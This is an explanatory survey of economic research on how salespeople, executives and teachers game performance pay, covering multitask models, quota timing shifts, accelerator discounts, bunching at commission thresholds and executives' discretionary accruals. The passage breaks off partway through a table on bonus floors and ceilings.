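# Documented gaming of incentive pay by salespeople, executives and teachers

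## Performance pay and what it means to game it

Performance pay is pay that depends on a recorded result. A salesperson earns a commission on each contract, a chief executive collects a bonus if the year's earnings reach a set figure, and some school authorities pay teachers more when their pupils do well in a standardised test. Economists call the party who pays for the work (an employer, the shareholders, a school authority) the principal and the party who does it the agent. The recorded result is the performance measure, and the rule that turns it into money is the pay formula.

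Principals base pay on measures because they usually cannot see what they would like to pay for. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), starts with an agent who chooses a level of effort e that the principal cannot see. She sees only a result, x = e + ε, where ε stands for market conditions, luck and measurement error. A flat wage gives the agent no financial reason to do more than he would anyway. Pay that rises with x does, but it also makes his income depend on ε, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that risk.

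Suppose pay is a fixed sum plus a share α of x. The agent then works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals α, so a larger share leads him to work more. The best share for the two parties together is α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² the variance of ε, and c″ the rate at which that burden rises with effort. The best share is therefore smaller when the measure is noisier or the agent dislikes risk more.

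Gaming cannot occur in this model because the agent has only one task and can raise x only by putting more effort into it. It becomes possible when he has several tasks and the measure weights them differently from the way the principal would.

### Gaming, effort and fraud

Gaming is action that raises an agent's pay under the formula but adds nothing to what the principal values, or reduces it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses a similar definition and lists some forms of gaming. Agents shift effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. They exploit classification rules so that their performance looks better without being better. They also time their decisions to catch a temporarily high reward.

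Gaming differs from ordinary extra effort in what the employer gets from it. A salesperson who makes ten more calls a week because of the commission and one who persuades a customer to sign in December instead of January both want the money, and both raise the performance measure. Because the employer could not measure what it really wanted, researchers have to infer gaming from patterns such as sales that surge before a deadline and sag after it, or scores that rise on the test that counts and stay flat on another test of the same subject. Many acts also combine gaming with useful effort. Drilling pupils in tested material teaches them that material, and it amounts to gaming only if what they lose elsewhere is worth at least as much as what they gain.

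*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes two cases that show the difference between gaming a bonus and committing fraud. Managers at a heavy-equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from their English plant to the Netherlands so that they could book the revenue in the quarter that counted for their bonus, then finished the assembly at great cost in a warehouse near the customer. The machines existed and the customer wanted them, but the company made less money on the order. At another firm, managers falsified sales records by shipping fruit baskets that weighed the same as the product and booking them as sales.

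Fraud fits the definition of gaming, because it raises pay and the principal gains nothing, but it needs separate treatment because different things deter it. A manager who considers shipping early weighs the bonus against some inconvenience, while one who considers shipping fruit also has to think about auditors, dismissal and the law. "Gaming" on its own therefore refers here to acts within the record-keeping rules. Jensen thinks people commonly start on one side of this line and end up on the other.

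### Several tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of the first form of gaming, the diversion of effort. Their main example was a dispute of the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written and oral expression in favour of the basic skills in the test. The opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus on the measurable part alone. Their argument can't be represented in a model with a single kind of effort. When there are two kinds, incentive pay affects how the agent divides his attention among his duties as well as encouraging him to work.

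In a simple example, a teacher spends 10 hours a week on preparation whatever the pay, with x hours going to a tested skill and y to an untested one. The value to the school is 2√(xy), so each skill is worth little without the other. An even split of 5 and 5 gives 2√25 = 10. Now the school adds a bonus for each hour's worth of progress in the tested skill only. An hour is equally tiring on either skill, so moving an hour from y to x raises pay and takes no extra effort. The value falls to 8 at 8 and 2, to 6 at 9 and 1, and to 0 at 10 and 0, where a teacher who cares only about pay will stop. Measured progress has doubled by then. A smaller bonus would not help, because even a token payment makes the tested skill the better-paid use of every hour. Longer hours would not help either, because 12 hours on x and none on y still give a value of 0.

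Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this, with a building contractor in place of the teacher. If one task is essential but cannot be measured, and the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if he does not mind risk. The proof assumes, as earlier models did not, that people like work up to some limit and will do that much without any incentive. The teacher's 10 hours represent that amount. Under a fixed wage, the contractor does not care how he divides this effort, so he is willing to follow the client's wishes. Any bonus on the measured task gives him a reason to favor that task.

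The result depends on strong assumptions about what the school values and how much effort each task takes the teacher, and either can fail. If the value were x + y instead of 2√(xy), the teacher would still move every hour to the tested skill, but the school would lose nothing. The amount of harm therefore depends on what the school values, even though the teacher responds only to the pay formula and the effort each task takes him. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider teachers for whom work on basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. For these teachers, a bonus for the tested skill also improves the untested one, which strengthens the case for paying it. Whether two tasks compete or support each other depends on the teaching itself and can't be determined from the pay formula.

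### How closely the measure follows the value

Baker (1992) argued in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, even a risk-neutral agent will generally not do what is best for the principal. The damage depends on how closely each action's effect on the measure matches its effect on the objective. A measure can track the objective closely for years because both rise in good times, and still respond to the wrong actions.

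Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later reduced the quality of a measure to two numbers, risk and distortion. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, set out the algebra. The vector f lists the effects of the agent's actions on value, and the vector g lists their effects on the measure. Distortion depends on the angle θ between them. The measure is perfectly aligned when the vectors point the same way (cos θ = 1) and useless for incentives when they are at right angles (cos θ = 0). The best bonus rate is FG cos θ/(G² + 2hσ²), where F and G are the lengths of the vectors, h is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure.

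The angle is a good guide to how much a bonus can achieve, but to predict what people will do, one needs to know which actions have value and which the measure counts. Two cases show this. In the first, two actions are equally valuable and the measure counts only one of them, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). In the second, which Holmström uses to represent manipulation, only one action has value but the measure counts both, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The cosine is about 0.71 in each. Suppose there is no noise and a units of either action cost the agent a²/2, separately for each action. Then the best bonus rate is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, and in both it secures half of the gain that a perfectly aligned measure would allow. But the agent in the first case neglects a useful action, while the agent in the second spends half his effort on a useless one that the principal pays for.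 If she paid the full rate of 1 in the second case, the cost of the useless half would wipe out the entire gain.

### Reading a contract for its predictions

Four questions put to a contract bring out most of what it implies about behaviour.

When pay depends on a measure, people should do more of what raises the measure more than it raises value, and less of what raises value without affecting the measure. Ederer and colleagues study a scheme to reduce this distortion. The employer commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and the worker must decide how much effort to put into each task before learning which formula applies. A worker who dislikes risk hedges by working on both. The employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the added risk, and the scheme needs some measure of both tasks, so it would not encourage teachers to teach a skill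 that is never tested.

Every measure covers a period that ends on a closing date. An agent has reason to make a timing shift, which means moving a sale from one period to another, only if the sale would earn him more in the other period.

Economists who study taxes call a point where the slope of a schedule changes a kink, and a point where its level jumps a notch (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). In pay plans, a bonus for reaching a sales quota is a notch, and a commission rate that steps up past a threshold is a kink. A notch gives anyone just short of it a strong reason to reach it, so results should pile up at or slightly above it. Holmström describes a salesperson who is far below a monthly target as the month ends. Further sales that month will earn no bonus, so he holds them back for a head start on the next. He may do the same once he has met the target. A straight-line formula, by contrast,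 pays the same for the next sale however many came before it.

Linear pay formulas remove the incentives to game that come from thresholds, but not those that come from what the measure counts. The teacher's bonus in the example above was linear, and it still led the teacher to shift all 10 hours. Jensen, who concludes that companies should remove every kink and jump from pay, therefore goes too far in claiming that purely linear formulas give people no incentive to game.

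Employees who record the number that determines their pay, or supply the judgements behind it, can change it without changing anything else. Those who help set the target for a bonus can likewise push it down. Managers who will earn a bonus for meeting a budget usually know more than their superiors about what their unit can do, and Jensen describes them arguing for low targets long before the year begins.

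Gibbs and colleagues separate manipulation that anyone could foresee when the contract is signed from manipulation that depends on what the agent learns afterwards. In the second kind, which they model on Baker's earlier paper, the agent discovers during the year that, under current conditions, some action raises the measure unusually far but is no better for the firm. He takes that action in some years and not in others, so nobody can say in advance how far incentives will be distorted. Ederer and colleagues make a similar point about agents who differ in which task they find easier and keep that to themselves. The better informed these agents are, the harder it is to foresee how they will game the scheme.

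Employers seem to anticipate some gaming when they choose contracts. Prendergast (1999) uses the multitask argument to predict that jobs with many opportunities to shift effort will have no explicit performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to American fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales while the managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Gibbs and colleagues surveyed managers in car dealerships and found signs that firms tied the main bonus to the least troublesome measure available and used further bonuses and supervisors' discretion partly to discourage manipulation. This evidence does not show what the employees would have done under other contracts, but it suggests that employers select formulas partly to limit gaming, and that studies of the formulas in use probably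 understate the gaming that a carelessly chosen measure would produce.

### What a full prediction names

"Teachers will game the test" is a weak prediction because it is hard to prove wrong. A full prediction names the action, its direction, where in the pay formula it occurs, and who takes it. "Salespeople slightly short of the quarter's target will bring forward orders due in the next quarter" includes all four, and sales records could contradict any of them.

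Jensen recalls watching the top managers of a durable-goods manufacturer struggle to reach an annual bonus target. In September they announced a 10 per cent price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the year closed. By November the target was clearly out of reach, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history, which fits an attempt to load costs onto a year already lost and make the next target easier. This is one man's recollection of an unnamed firm, and a company with real bad news in November would have looked much the same. It is still a useful illustration, because someone who knew only the bonus plan could have predicted that managers would pull profit into the year while the target was within reach and push it out once it was not. With a little knowledge of who set prices and approved write-offs, they could also have predicted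 which managers would do it.

Predicting the specific action people will take is harder than predicting where and in which direction they will push. The plan makes it predictable that they will bring revenue forward, but not that they will use a price rise dated 2 January or ship half-built machines to a Dutch warehouse. Principals seldom know everything their agents are able to do. Ederer and colleagues note that Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract offers the best guarantee against the worst case in this situation. How much the principal loses may depend mostly on the specific action people take.

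## Salespeople: quotas, bonuses and accelerating commissions

Sales work is a good place to test such predictions, because companies record what each person sells and when, and many write thresholds into the contract. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, cites a survey in which 72 per cent of firms paid their salespeople bonuses and 58 per cent paid them commission. The usual bonus is a lump sum for reaching a monthly, quarterly or annual quota. Many plans also have an accelerator, a kink in the pay schedule where the commission rate rises.

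### Effort under a lump-sum bonus

Steenburgh uses a small model to work out how a bonus should affect effort. A salesperson can make at most one sale a month and earns a bonus if she makes at least two in three months. Each month she chooses θ, her chance of making a sale. The effort lowers her payoff by θ²/2, so raising θ is harder when it is already high. Earning the bonus raises her payoff by Δ, set here at 0.6.

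Her choices are easiest to find by starting with the last month. If she enters month three with one sale, a second will earn the bonus. Her expected gain is 0.6θ − θ²/2, so she chooses θ = 0.6, which maximizes it. If she has no sales or already has two, another sale won't change whether she gets the bonus, so she chooses θ = 0.

In month two she has to consider her position in month three. Entering month three one sale short is worth 0.18 to her, because she will then have a 60 per cent chance of a bonus worth 0.6, less 0.18 for effort. If she made a sale in month one, another sale now secures the full 0.6 and a miss leaves her with 0.18, so she sets θ equal to the difference, 0.42. If she made no sale in month one, a sale now only gets her to the position worth 0.18, so she chooses θ = 0.18. In month one she compares 0.268, the value of starting month two with a sale, with 0.016, the value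 of starting it without one, and chooses a θ of about 0.25.

A salesperson who sells in month one but not in month two therefore puts in effort of 0.25 in the first month, 0.42 in the second and 0.6 in the third. Salespeople who sell in both of the first two months, or in neither, stop working in the third.

In a whole sales force of such people, 61 per cent have no sale by month three and 11 per cent already have two, so only 28 per cent still have a reason to work. Average sales per person fall from 0.25 in month one to 0.24 in month two and 0.17 in month three, even though the bonus makes some individuals hurry before the deadline. If a company's sales do surge in the final month, something outside this model is probably involved, such as salespeople who put work off, customers who like to buy at the end of a quarter, or orders that somebody moved.

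### Moving orders across the deadline

Salespeople can pull orders in from the next period, which Steenburgh calls forward selling, or push orders out into it, which he calls delayed selling.

The example can be extended to cover both. Suppose a customer is ready to order without further effort from the salesperson, either at the end of month three or at the start of the next quarter, and the order counts as the one sale for that month. In the new quarter the order is worth about 0.22 to any salesperson, because starting a quarter with an order is worth 0.27 and starting without one is worth 0.05. In the old quarter it is worth 0.42 to a salesperson who is one sale short, because it turns a position worth 0.18 into a certain bonus, and it is worth nothing to everyone else. The salesperson who is one short therefore takes the order before the quarter ends, while colleagues who have met the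 quota or can't reach it delay theirs until the next quarter. The company sells the same amount either way but becomes more likely to owe a bonus.

Extra effort and shifted timing should show up differently in sales records. A salesperson who brings an order forward from January raises December's sales at January's expense, while one who finds a new customer in December need not reduce January's sales. Company totals can hide both effects, though. For example, if some salespeople bring forward as many orders as others delay, total sales don't change.

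### Sales over the fiscal year

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of such gaming in American manufacturers' sales. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from ordinary seasonal changes. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. According to the estimates that Steenburgh reproduces, office machine makers' sales rose by 4.3 per cent at the end of the year and fell by 4.4 per cent at the start of the next. The figures were 5.3 and 6.4 per cent for computers, and 6.2 and 4.1 per cent for optical supplies.

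Gains and losses of about the same size are consistent with salespeople mostly moving orders between fiscal years. But Oyer had not seen the contracts and assumed, reasonably, that bonuses depended on the fiscal year. The same pattern could also come from executives with their own annual targets, or from people who work hard before the deadline and less hard afterwards.

In an earlier version of this work, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer (1995) found that average prices in many industries were substantially lower towards the end of the fiscal year, which suggests that salespeople were offering discounts to close deals. But price cuts could not explain the whole rise in sales. The size of the effects also varied with the type of product, how firms distributed it and the turnover of salespeople in the industry. Oyer thought the results fitted a model in which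 all salespeople can vary their effort but only some can influence when their customers buy. If that is right, the same quota will shift the timing of sales in some industries but not in others.

### One company's bonuses, month by month

Steenburgh studied 2,570 salespeople at a Fortune 500 manufacturer of office equipment, whose products ranged from desktop to room-sized machines. He had the terms of their pay contract and 50,106 monthly records, from January 1999 to December 2001, of each person's sales and quota. The company paid a bonus for meeting the quota in each of the first three quarters, a larger bonus for meeting the annual quota, a basic commission on all revenue, and an extra "overachievement" commission on revenue above the annual quota. These incentives made up about half of a salesperson's pay.

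He first used averages for each sales force and looked only for year-end effects, as an analyst unaware of the quarterly bonuses might. December revenue was about 20 per cent above that of an ordinary month, though this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and January revenue was 29 per cent below. By these estimates, the bonus only brought sales forward. When he added the quarterly bonuses to the analysis, December's gain rose to 77 per cent and January's loss to 31 per cent, so the loss could account for only 41 per cent of the gain.

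The first version went wrong because it treated March, June and September as ordinary months. Sales rose in those months, when quarterly bonuses were at stake, and did not fall in the months that followed. Including them raised the estimate of an ordinary month's sales to about $110,000 for an account manager, who sold the company's basic products, when a more accurate figure was about $90,000. The high baseline made sales look weak in December and very weak in January.

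This correction applies only partly to Oyer's figures, which compare whole quarters. If his companies paid quarterly bonuses, those bonuses raised sales in the middle of the year and made the year-end gain look too small. But the first quarter would normally have had a quarterly bonus too, so the higher baseline does not explain why first-quarter sales were low.

In his main analysis, Steenburgh gave each salesperson a separate baseline and sorted the salespeople by how much of the quota they had reached before the final month. In the estimates for the annual quota, the average baseline was $70,800 in monthly revenue.

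| Share of annual quota reached by the end of November | Change in December | Change in January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quota already met | +92.4 | −9.6 |
| 11/12 to all of it | +59.4 | −11.3 |
| 8/12 to 11/12 | +80.5 | −10.8 |
| 4/12 to 8/12 | +49.0 | −0.8 |
| Up to 4/12 | +22.6 | −2.6 |
| Zero or below | −25.8 | −6.0 |

Adjusted for the number of salespeople in each position, December sales were $62,000 above the baseline and January sales were $6,300 below it. On these figures, forward selling would explain about 10 per cent of the year-end rise. The January figure is uncertain (the 90 per cent interval runs from a fall of $12,300 to a rise of $300), and Steenburgh concludes that he has no real evidence of timing shifts. Even if January sales fell by $12,300, timing shifts would explain only about a fifth of the rise. He found no dip after the quarterly deadlines.

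His separate estimates for the six sales forces are a little less reassuring. Account managers were more than half of the sample. In January, those who had already met the annual quota sold about $16,000 less than their baseline, a loss equal to about a fifth of their December gain. The estimate is more than three times its standard deviation. For account managers who were close to the quota, the January loss was more than a quarter of the December gain. Some account managers probably did move orders from January to December, although most of the group's extra December revenue did not come out of January.

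A dip in January sales is also an imperfect measure of forward selling. Sales can dip just as much because salespeople rest after a hard December, and orders pulled forward from February or March don't reduce January sales.

### Separating the salespeople from their customers

A company may buy photocopiers in December because its budget is about to expire, regardless of how the salesperson is paid. To account for this, Steenburgh used the revenue of about 800 smaller firms that resold the manufacturer's products to small and rural customers. These resellers earned a flat commission and, in the last year, a monthly bonus as well, so they had no special reason to concentrate their sales at the end of a quarter. Their sales still peaked then, most of all in December, and dropped in January. Customers evidently had their own seasonal buying pattern, so he attributed to the bonuses only what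 the manufacturer's salespeople sold beyond it.

The comparison works if the manufacturer's direct customers showed the same buying pattern just as strongly. They included large corporations and government agencies, which may well have had more budget to use up in December than a small rural business did. The table gives some reason to doubt the comparison. A salesperson who had reached less than a third of her annual quota by the end of November had almost no chance of earning the bonus, and the three-month model predicts that she would give up. But in three of the five specialist sales forces, such salespeople sold $32,000 to $52,000 more than their baseline in December. These increases are well beyond statistical noise, and the bonus can hardly explain them.

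Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, studied 348 salespeople over the same three years at what appears to be the same company. Their results show how much depends on this adjustment. They multiplied an index of the resellers' sales by a constant to estimate what the company's own salespeople would have sold without bonuses. With a constant of about 50, the index reproduces the salespeople's revenue almost exactly, and the bonuses seem to have had no effect. Their model puts the constant at about 30, which leaves actual revenue well above the estimate at the end of each quarter, and they attribute the difference to bonuses. So the finding that timing shifts were few looks more secure than the finding that bonuses caused the rest of the increase, and some of the sales that Steenburgh attributes to effort probably came from customers spending their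 budgets.

He had expected to find more gaming. Selling durable equipment takes long and close contact with each customer, which should let a salesperson influence when the deal closes, and many customers were trading in machines that still worked. Managers met each salesperson at least monthly to review pending deals, and some knew the customers personally, so holding back an order was risky. But managers had no reason to stop salespeople from bringing orders forward, and he found no convincing sign of that either. He thinks the customers are the likelier explanation. If they buy only when they have money left in the budget, a salesperson who tries to move the date may lose the sale.

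### Salespeople who have already met the quota

The salespeople at this company who had met the annual quota by the end of November had the largest December gains, although in the three-month model a salesperson stops working once she has met her quota. They kept selling because their contract paid a higher commission above the annual quota. Chung and colleagues report that it provided a monthly salary averaging $3,585, a commission of 1.5 per cent, $1,500 for meeting each quarterly quota, $4,000 for meeting the annual one, and a further 3 per cent on any revenue above the annual quota. Another $100,000 of revenue therefore earned a salesperson $1,500 before she met the annual quota and $4,500 afterwards. Chung and colleagues found that this overachievement commission kept the best performers productive after they had earned the bonus. It also gave them a reason to pull January's orders into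 December, which fits the January dip among account managers who had already met the quota.

The quarterly results are harder to reconcile with the model. No extra commission began at the quarterly quota, yet salespeople who had met it a month early sold $38,700 more than their baseline in the last month of the quarter, again the largest gain of any group. Every sale still counted towards their annual quota. Many were probably also having a good year. Steenburgh compares each person with his or her own average, so a lucky run will appear as a gain in the months when that person is ahead, even without extra effort.

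Salespeople who fell behind mostly behaved as the model predicts. Chung and colleagues calculated how much of their quota salespeople needed to have reached, on average, to go on to sell what the company expected in the final month of the quarter. It was about 25 per cent in March, 35 per cent in June, 45 per cent in September and close to 70 per cent in December. Early in the year, salespeople who had a poor quarter could still hope for the annual bonus. By December, those who were behind had little left to hope for, and they gave up at levels that would not have discouraged them in spring. The quarterly bonuses helped weaker performers most, by keeping them on course for the annual quota.

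Like Steenburgh, Chung and colleagues found no sign of timing shifts. They checked whether salespeople who had done well against one quarter's quota sold more in the first month of the next, as they would if they had been saving up orders. They found no significant relation. The check could miss some gaming, because salespeople too far behind to meet their quota also have a reason to delay orders. If people at both ends do it, a straight line fitted to the data may be flat. Managers at the company said they watched closely for such shifts.

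The company had also removed a common reason for holding sales back, which is that selling more this year can raise next year's quota. Managers adjusted quotas by the performance of the whole group, and Chung and colleagues found no evidence that an individual who met the quota got a tougher one the next year. They contrast this with a plan that Misra and Nair studied, in which quotas rose with past sales and commission had a ceiling.

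A flat commission gives salespeople no reason to move orders, but a bonus can get the same sales for less money, as an example from Chung and colleagues shows. A salesperson earns a commission of 10 per unit, and the effort of selling e units is equivalent to losing e² in pay. She does best by selling 5 units, which leaves her with 50 − 25 = 25. If the company adds a bonus of 30 for selling 10, she sells 10, which leaves her with 100 + 30 − 100 = 30. The company pays her 130. To get 10 units by commission alone, it would have to pay 20 per unit, or 200 in total. The bonus is cheaper because it concentrates the reward on sales she would not otherwise have made. It works only if the company knows roughly where to set the quota. In a second version of the example, where selling takes twice as much effort, a salesperson who starts with no sales sells 2.5 units with or without a quota of 10.

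### What an accelerator pays for moving a deal

An accelerator rewards salespeople for bunching sales into one period. Suppose a salesperson earns 5 per cent on her first $1m of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that, and she has two deals of $1m each. If she closes one in each of two quarters, she earns $50,000 twice, or $100,000. If she closes both in the same quarter, the second deal pays 10 per cent and she earns $150,000. The company then pays her $50,000 more in commission on the same $2m of sales.

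Now suppose the second customer will sign early only for a discount. The salesperson would earn 10 per cent of the discounted price this quarter, or $50,000 for closing at full price next quarter, so she gains by closing early at any discount below 50 per cent. With 20 per cent off, she earns $80,000, a gain of $30,000, while the company gives up $200,000 in revenue and pays her the extra $30,000. With 45 per cent off, she gains only $5,000, and the company loses $450,000 in revenue to bring the sale forward by a few weeks.

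She can afford to offer such a large discount because she bears only a tenth of it. A flat rate of 7.5 per cent would also pay her $150,000 for the two deals, but it would pay the same whenever they closed, so even a 1 per cent discount to hurry the customer would cost her money.

A salesperson can also gain by delaying a deal. If she has one deal this quarter and expects a big one next quarter, she gains by holding the first back so that both close together. Her pay formula and list of likely deals show whether she will want to speed up or delay each deal, and the largest discount she would accept to do so. They don't show how large a discount she will actually need, because that depends on how much the customer minds the change of date and whether the customer has noticed how keen she is.

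### Discounts in enterprise software

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found this happening at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large, complicated systems that companies buy to run their operations. The vendor paid accelerating commissions. James Kwak, who had worked for two companies in the industry, explains in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that such plans normally pay a fairly low percentage up to a quota, a higher one beyond it, and much higher ones as sales keep rising. He says that nearly all companies in the industry use some version of this plan. A salesperson who exactly meets the quota earns a comfortable income, and one who doubles or triples it can earn more than almost anyone in the company except the chief executive.

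According to Kwak's summary, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth around $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30 per cent. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed one quarter earlier or later, to measure how much they stood to gain from the actual date. He estimated how much extra discount the salesperson had given to make the deal close in the quarter that paid the salesperson more.

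Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices when the timing suited their own pay. Larkin estimates that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. At about 1,100 average-sized deals a year, that is roughly $23m to $31m annually. Discounts were largest at the beginning and end of the quarter, which would make sense if salespeople were rushing some deals to beat the deadline and holding others until just after it.

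Larkin tested whether the vendor charged less near deadlines because the customers who waited were less willing to pay, and reports that this does not account for the result. A reader who replied to Kwak, and who had spent 25 years in the industry, blamed the executives. In this reader's experience, salespeople could rarely give 30 per cent off without approval from above, most were below quota in any quarter anyway, and the pressure came from managers chasing quarterly numbers. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, did find sales managers manipulating their subordinates' quotas to meet their own. But a general push to close deals before the end of the quarter should lower prices for every salesperson, so it would not explain why discounts varied with how much each salesperson gained from the deal's timing.

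The 6 to 8 per cent measures the cost of mispricing, not the overall value of the plan. Kwak points out that the extra work accelerating commissions get from salespeople may be worth more than the money lost in discounts. Larkin also suggests that they may attract overconfident people, who work harder than is sensible because they overestimate their chances of reaching the top rates. Kwak suspects that the real obstacle to change is that experienced salespeople would assume any new plan was a pay cut.

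The software vendor Larkin studied lost a lot of money when salespeople shifted the timing of deals, while the manufacturer Steenburgh studied seems to have lost very little, even though both companies' pay formulas rewarded moving orders. One difference was how much a salesperson could gain. The manufacturer's quarterly bonus was $1,500, and a salesperson might not jeopardise a customer relationship for that. A software salesperson could earn far more by choosing the right quarter for a single deal. Software salespeople could also offer large discounts, which were normal in their trade, to customers who did not want to change the date.

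Unlike Oyer, Steenburgh had data on revenue but not on prices. If a salesperson at the manufacturer had won over a hesitant customer in December by cutting the price, his method would have counted the sale as effort. Oyer found that prices fell at year-end in many industries, which suggests that this could have happened, though nothing in Steenburgh's account shows that his salespeople had much control over prices.

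### Bunching where theory predicts a gap

Accelerators should also affect effort. A salesperson just below one will earn a higher commission rate on sales beyond it, so she has little reason to stop there. She should either continue past it, if she can reach it without too much strain, or stop well short.

A simple model gives the size of the gap. Suppose selling an amount s takes cs²/2 in effort, where c varies between sellers, and the commission rate rises from r₁ to r₂ on sales beyond a threshold K. The best choice is s = r₁/c for a seller who stays below the threshold and s = r₂/c for one who passes it. The two choices are equally good when c = (r₁ + r₂)/2K. Sellers with a slightly higher c stop just below 2r₁/(r₁ + r₂) of the threshold, and those with a slightly lower c go on to just above 2r₂/(r₁ + r₂) of it. If the rate rises from 1.5 to 1.8 times some basic rate, nobody should finish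 between 91 and 109 per cent of the threshold. Luck and uneven demand would fill in the gap somewhat, but results should still be scarce there.

Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, tested this prediction with the 2016 sales of 103 small menswear stores run by one Chinese company. Each store had a team of two to seven people, and everyone's commission depended on the team's monthly sales. The target was the store's sales in the same month of 2015. Reaching it was worth $18.76 to each member, including a small penalty avoided, and raised the commission rate to 1.5 times the basic rate. The rate rose to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130 per cent of the target and to twice the basic rate at 160 per cent, with no lump sum at either point. Standard theory therefore predicts that monthly sales will bunch at the target and leave gaps around the two higher thresholds.

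The 1,143 monthly results did bunch at the target, with about 30 per cent more than expected falling just above it. But there were also 22 per cent more than expected at the 130 per cent threshold, where theory predicts a gap. At the 160 per cent threshold, the monthly results showed no clear excess or gap.

Monthly totals are an imprecise test, because a store can start the month so well or so badly that no threshold matters by the end. Kuhn and Yu therefore looked at the last day of the month, a team's final chance to reach a threshold, in stores that were less than three typical days' sales from one. They compared it with other days, when a team that fell short could still catch up. On last days, an unusual number of teams beat the threshold by less than $100. This was true at the target and at both accelerators, although the evidence for the 160 per cent threshold was weaker (p = 0.058).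 They found no significant bunching at made-up thresholds from 70 to 210 per cent of the target.

Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams treated the thresholds as goals. Pay slips labelled the four bands of sales "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and staff and managers said that team leaders often rallied people towards the next threshold when it was close. In Kuhn and Yu's model, members get a symbolic reward, a jump in satisfaction, when the team reaches a threshold, and this has the same effect as a cash bonus paid at that point. They found no promotion, job security or other payment that depended on the thresholds.

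The extra pay from reaching an accelerator was also small. Judging from average pay and sales, passing the 130 per cent threshold raised each member's earnings on a further $100 of sales by about 30 or 40 cents, so even a little pride could have outweighed the money.

Kuhn and Yu also considered loss aversion, the tendency to dislike falling short of a reference point more than one enjoys passing it. This would also produce bunching if the dislike of falling short outweighed the rise in the commission rate. They prefer shared goals as the explanation because bunching was much stronger in larger teams. If members had each privately wanted to reach "Excellent" and chosen their effort alone, bunching should have faded as teams grew, since each person could leave the work to the others. A shared goal helps larger teams more because they have more people to coordinate.

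Kuhn and Yu note that Kleven's review found little research on kinks of this kind and little evidence of the predicted gap in results around them. They also cite a study of retirement in Germany that found bunching at such kinks, apparently because people did not understand the pension rules. How an employer presents a bonus can also matter. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) report signs of harm at car dealerships that received bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed the target.

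Timing shifts cannot explain the bunching in the clothing stores, where Kuhn and Yu call shifting sales "essentially impossible". This is plausible because between 50 and 90 per cent of the people who walked in bought something. They tried on clothes that the staff fetched from storage, and there was no long negotiation that a salesperson could hurry or delay. A store sold about eleven items on an average day. The staff could, however, serve customers more quickly and attentively, which the company wanted. Average sales on the last day of the month were higher when a threshold was within reach, so this bunching came with additional sales for the company and does not count as gaming.

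## Executives: annual bonuses with a floor and a ceiling

The staff of the Chinese clothing stores could reach a sales threshold only by selling more clothes. An executive with a bonus based on annual earnings can also move profit from one year to another without changing the sales themselves. This is possible because earnings depend partly on judgements about when to count income and costs, and executives make or approve many of those judgements.

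### What accruals are

If a company delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in February, normal accounting rules count the sale towards December's earnings. If the company buys a lorry, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the lorry. Earnings therefore differ from cash flow by accruals, which Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) define as components of earnings that current cash flows do not reflect.

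Accounting standards fix some accruals and leave others to managers. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, calls the second kind discretionary accruals and gives examples. Managers can choose how to depreciate equipment, speed up or delay deliveries at the end of the year, and decide how to split a factory's overheads between goods sold and goods still in stock. These choices move profit from one year to another, as a salesperson's early order moves a sale, but they don't create profit in the long run. If a company assumes that a lorry will last ten years and it lasts six, the cost left out of the early years is charged later.

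### Three zones in one formula

Healy read executives' bonus contracts and found that many give them reasons to report less profit as well as more. Earlier researchers had assumed that a bonus based on earnings always gives executives a reason to report more. Healy's formula for the bonus is B = p·min{U′, max{E − L, 0}}, where E is the year's reported earnings and L is the floor. Below the floor, the bonus is zero. Above it, the executive receives a share p of each further dollar until earnings reach the ceiling, U = L + U′, where the bonus stops growing.

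Real plans of the time were similar. In 1980 Standard Oil of California set aside 2 per cent of the amount by which its income exceeded 6 per cent of its capital. Gulf Oil set aside 6 per cent of its earnings above a similar floor, up to a tenth of the dividends on its shares. A committee of directors then divided the pool among the executives, whereas in Healy's model one manager receives the whole bonus.

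He assumes that the manager first learns the year's earnings excluding discretionary accruals, and then chooses those accruals. She can add or subtract up to a limit K, but her adjustments must cancel out over two years, so any profit she adds this year comes off next year's. With a floor of 100, a ceiling of 150 and a limit of 10, she will do the following.

| Earnings before discretionary accruals | Accrual she chooses | Reported earnings | Earnings that count towards the bonus |
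| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | −10 | 75 | 0 |
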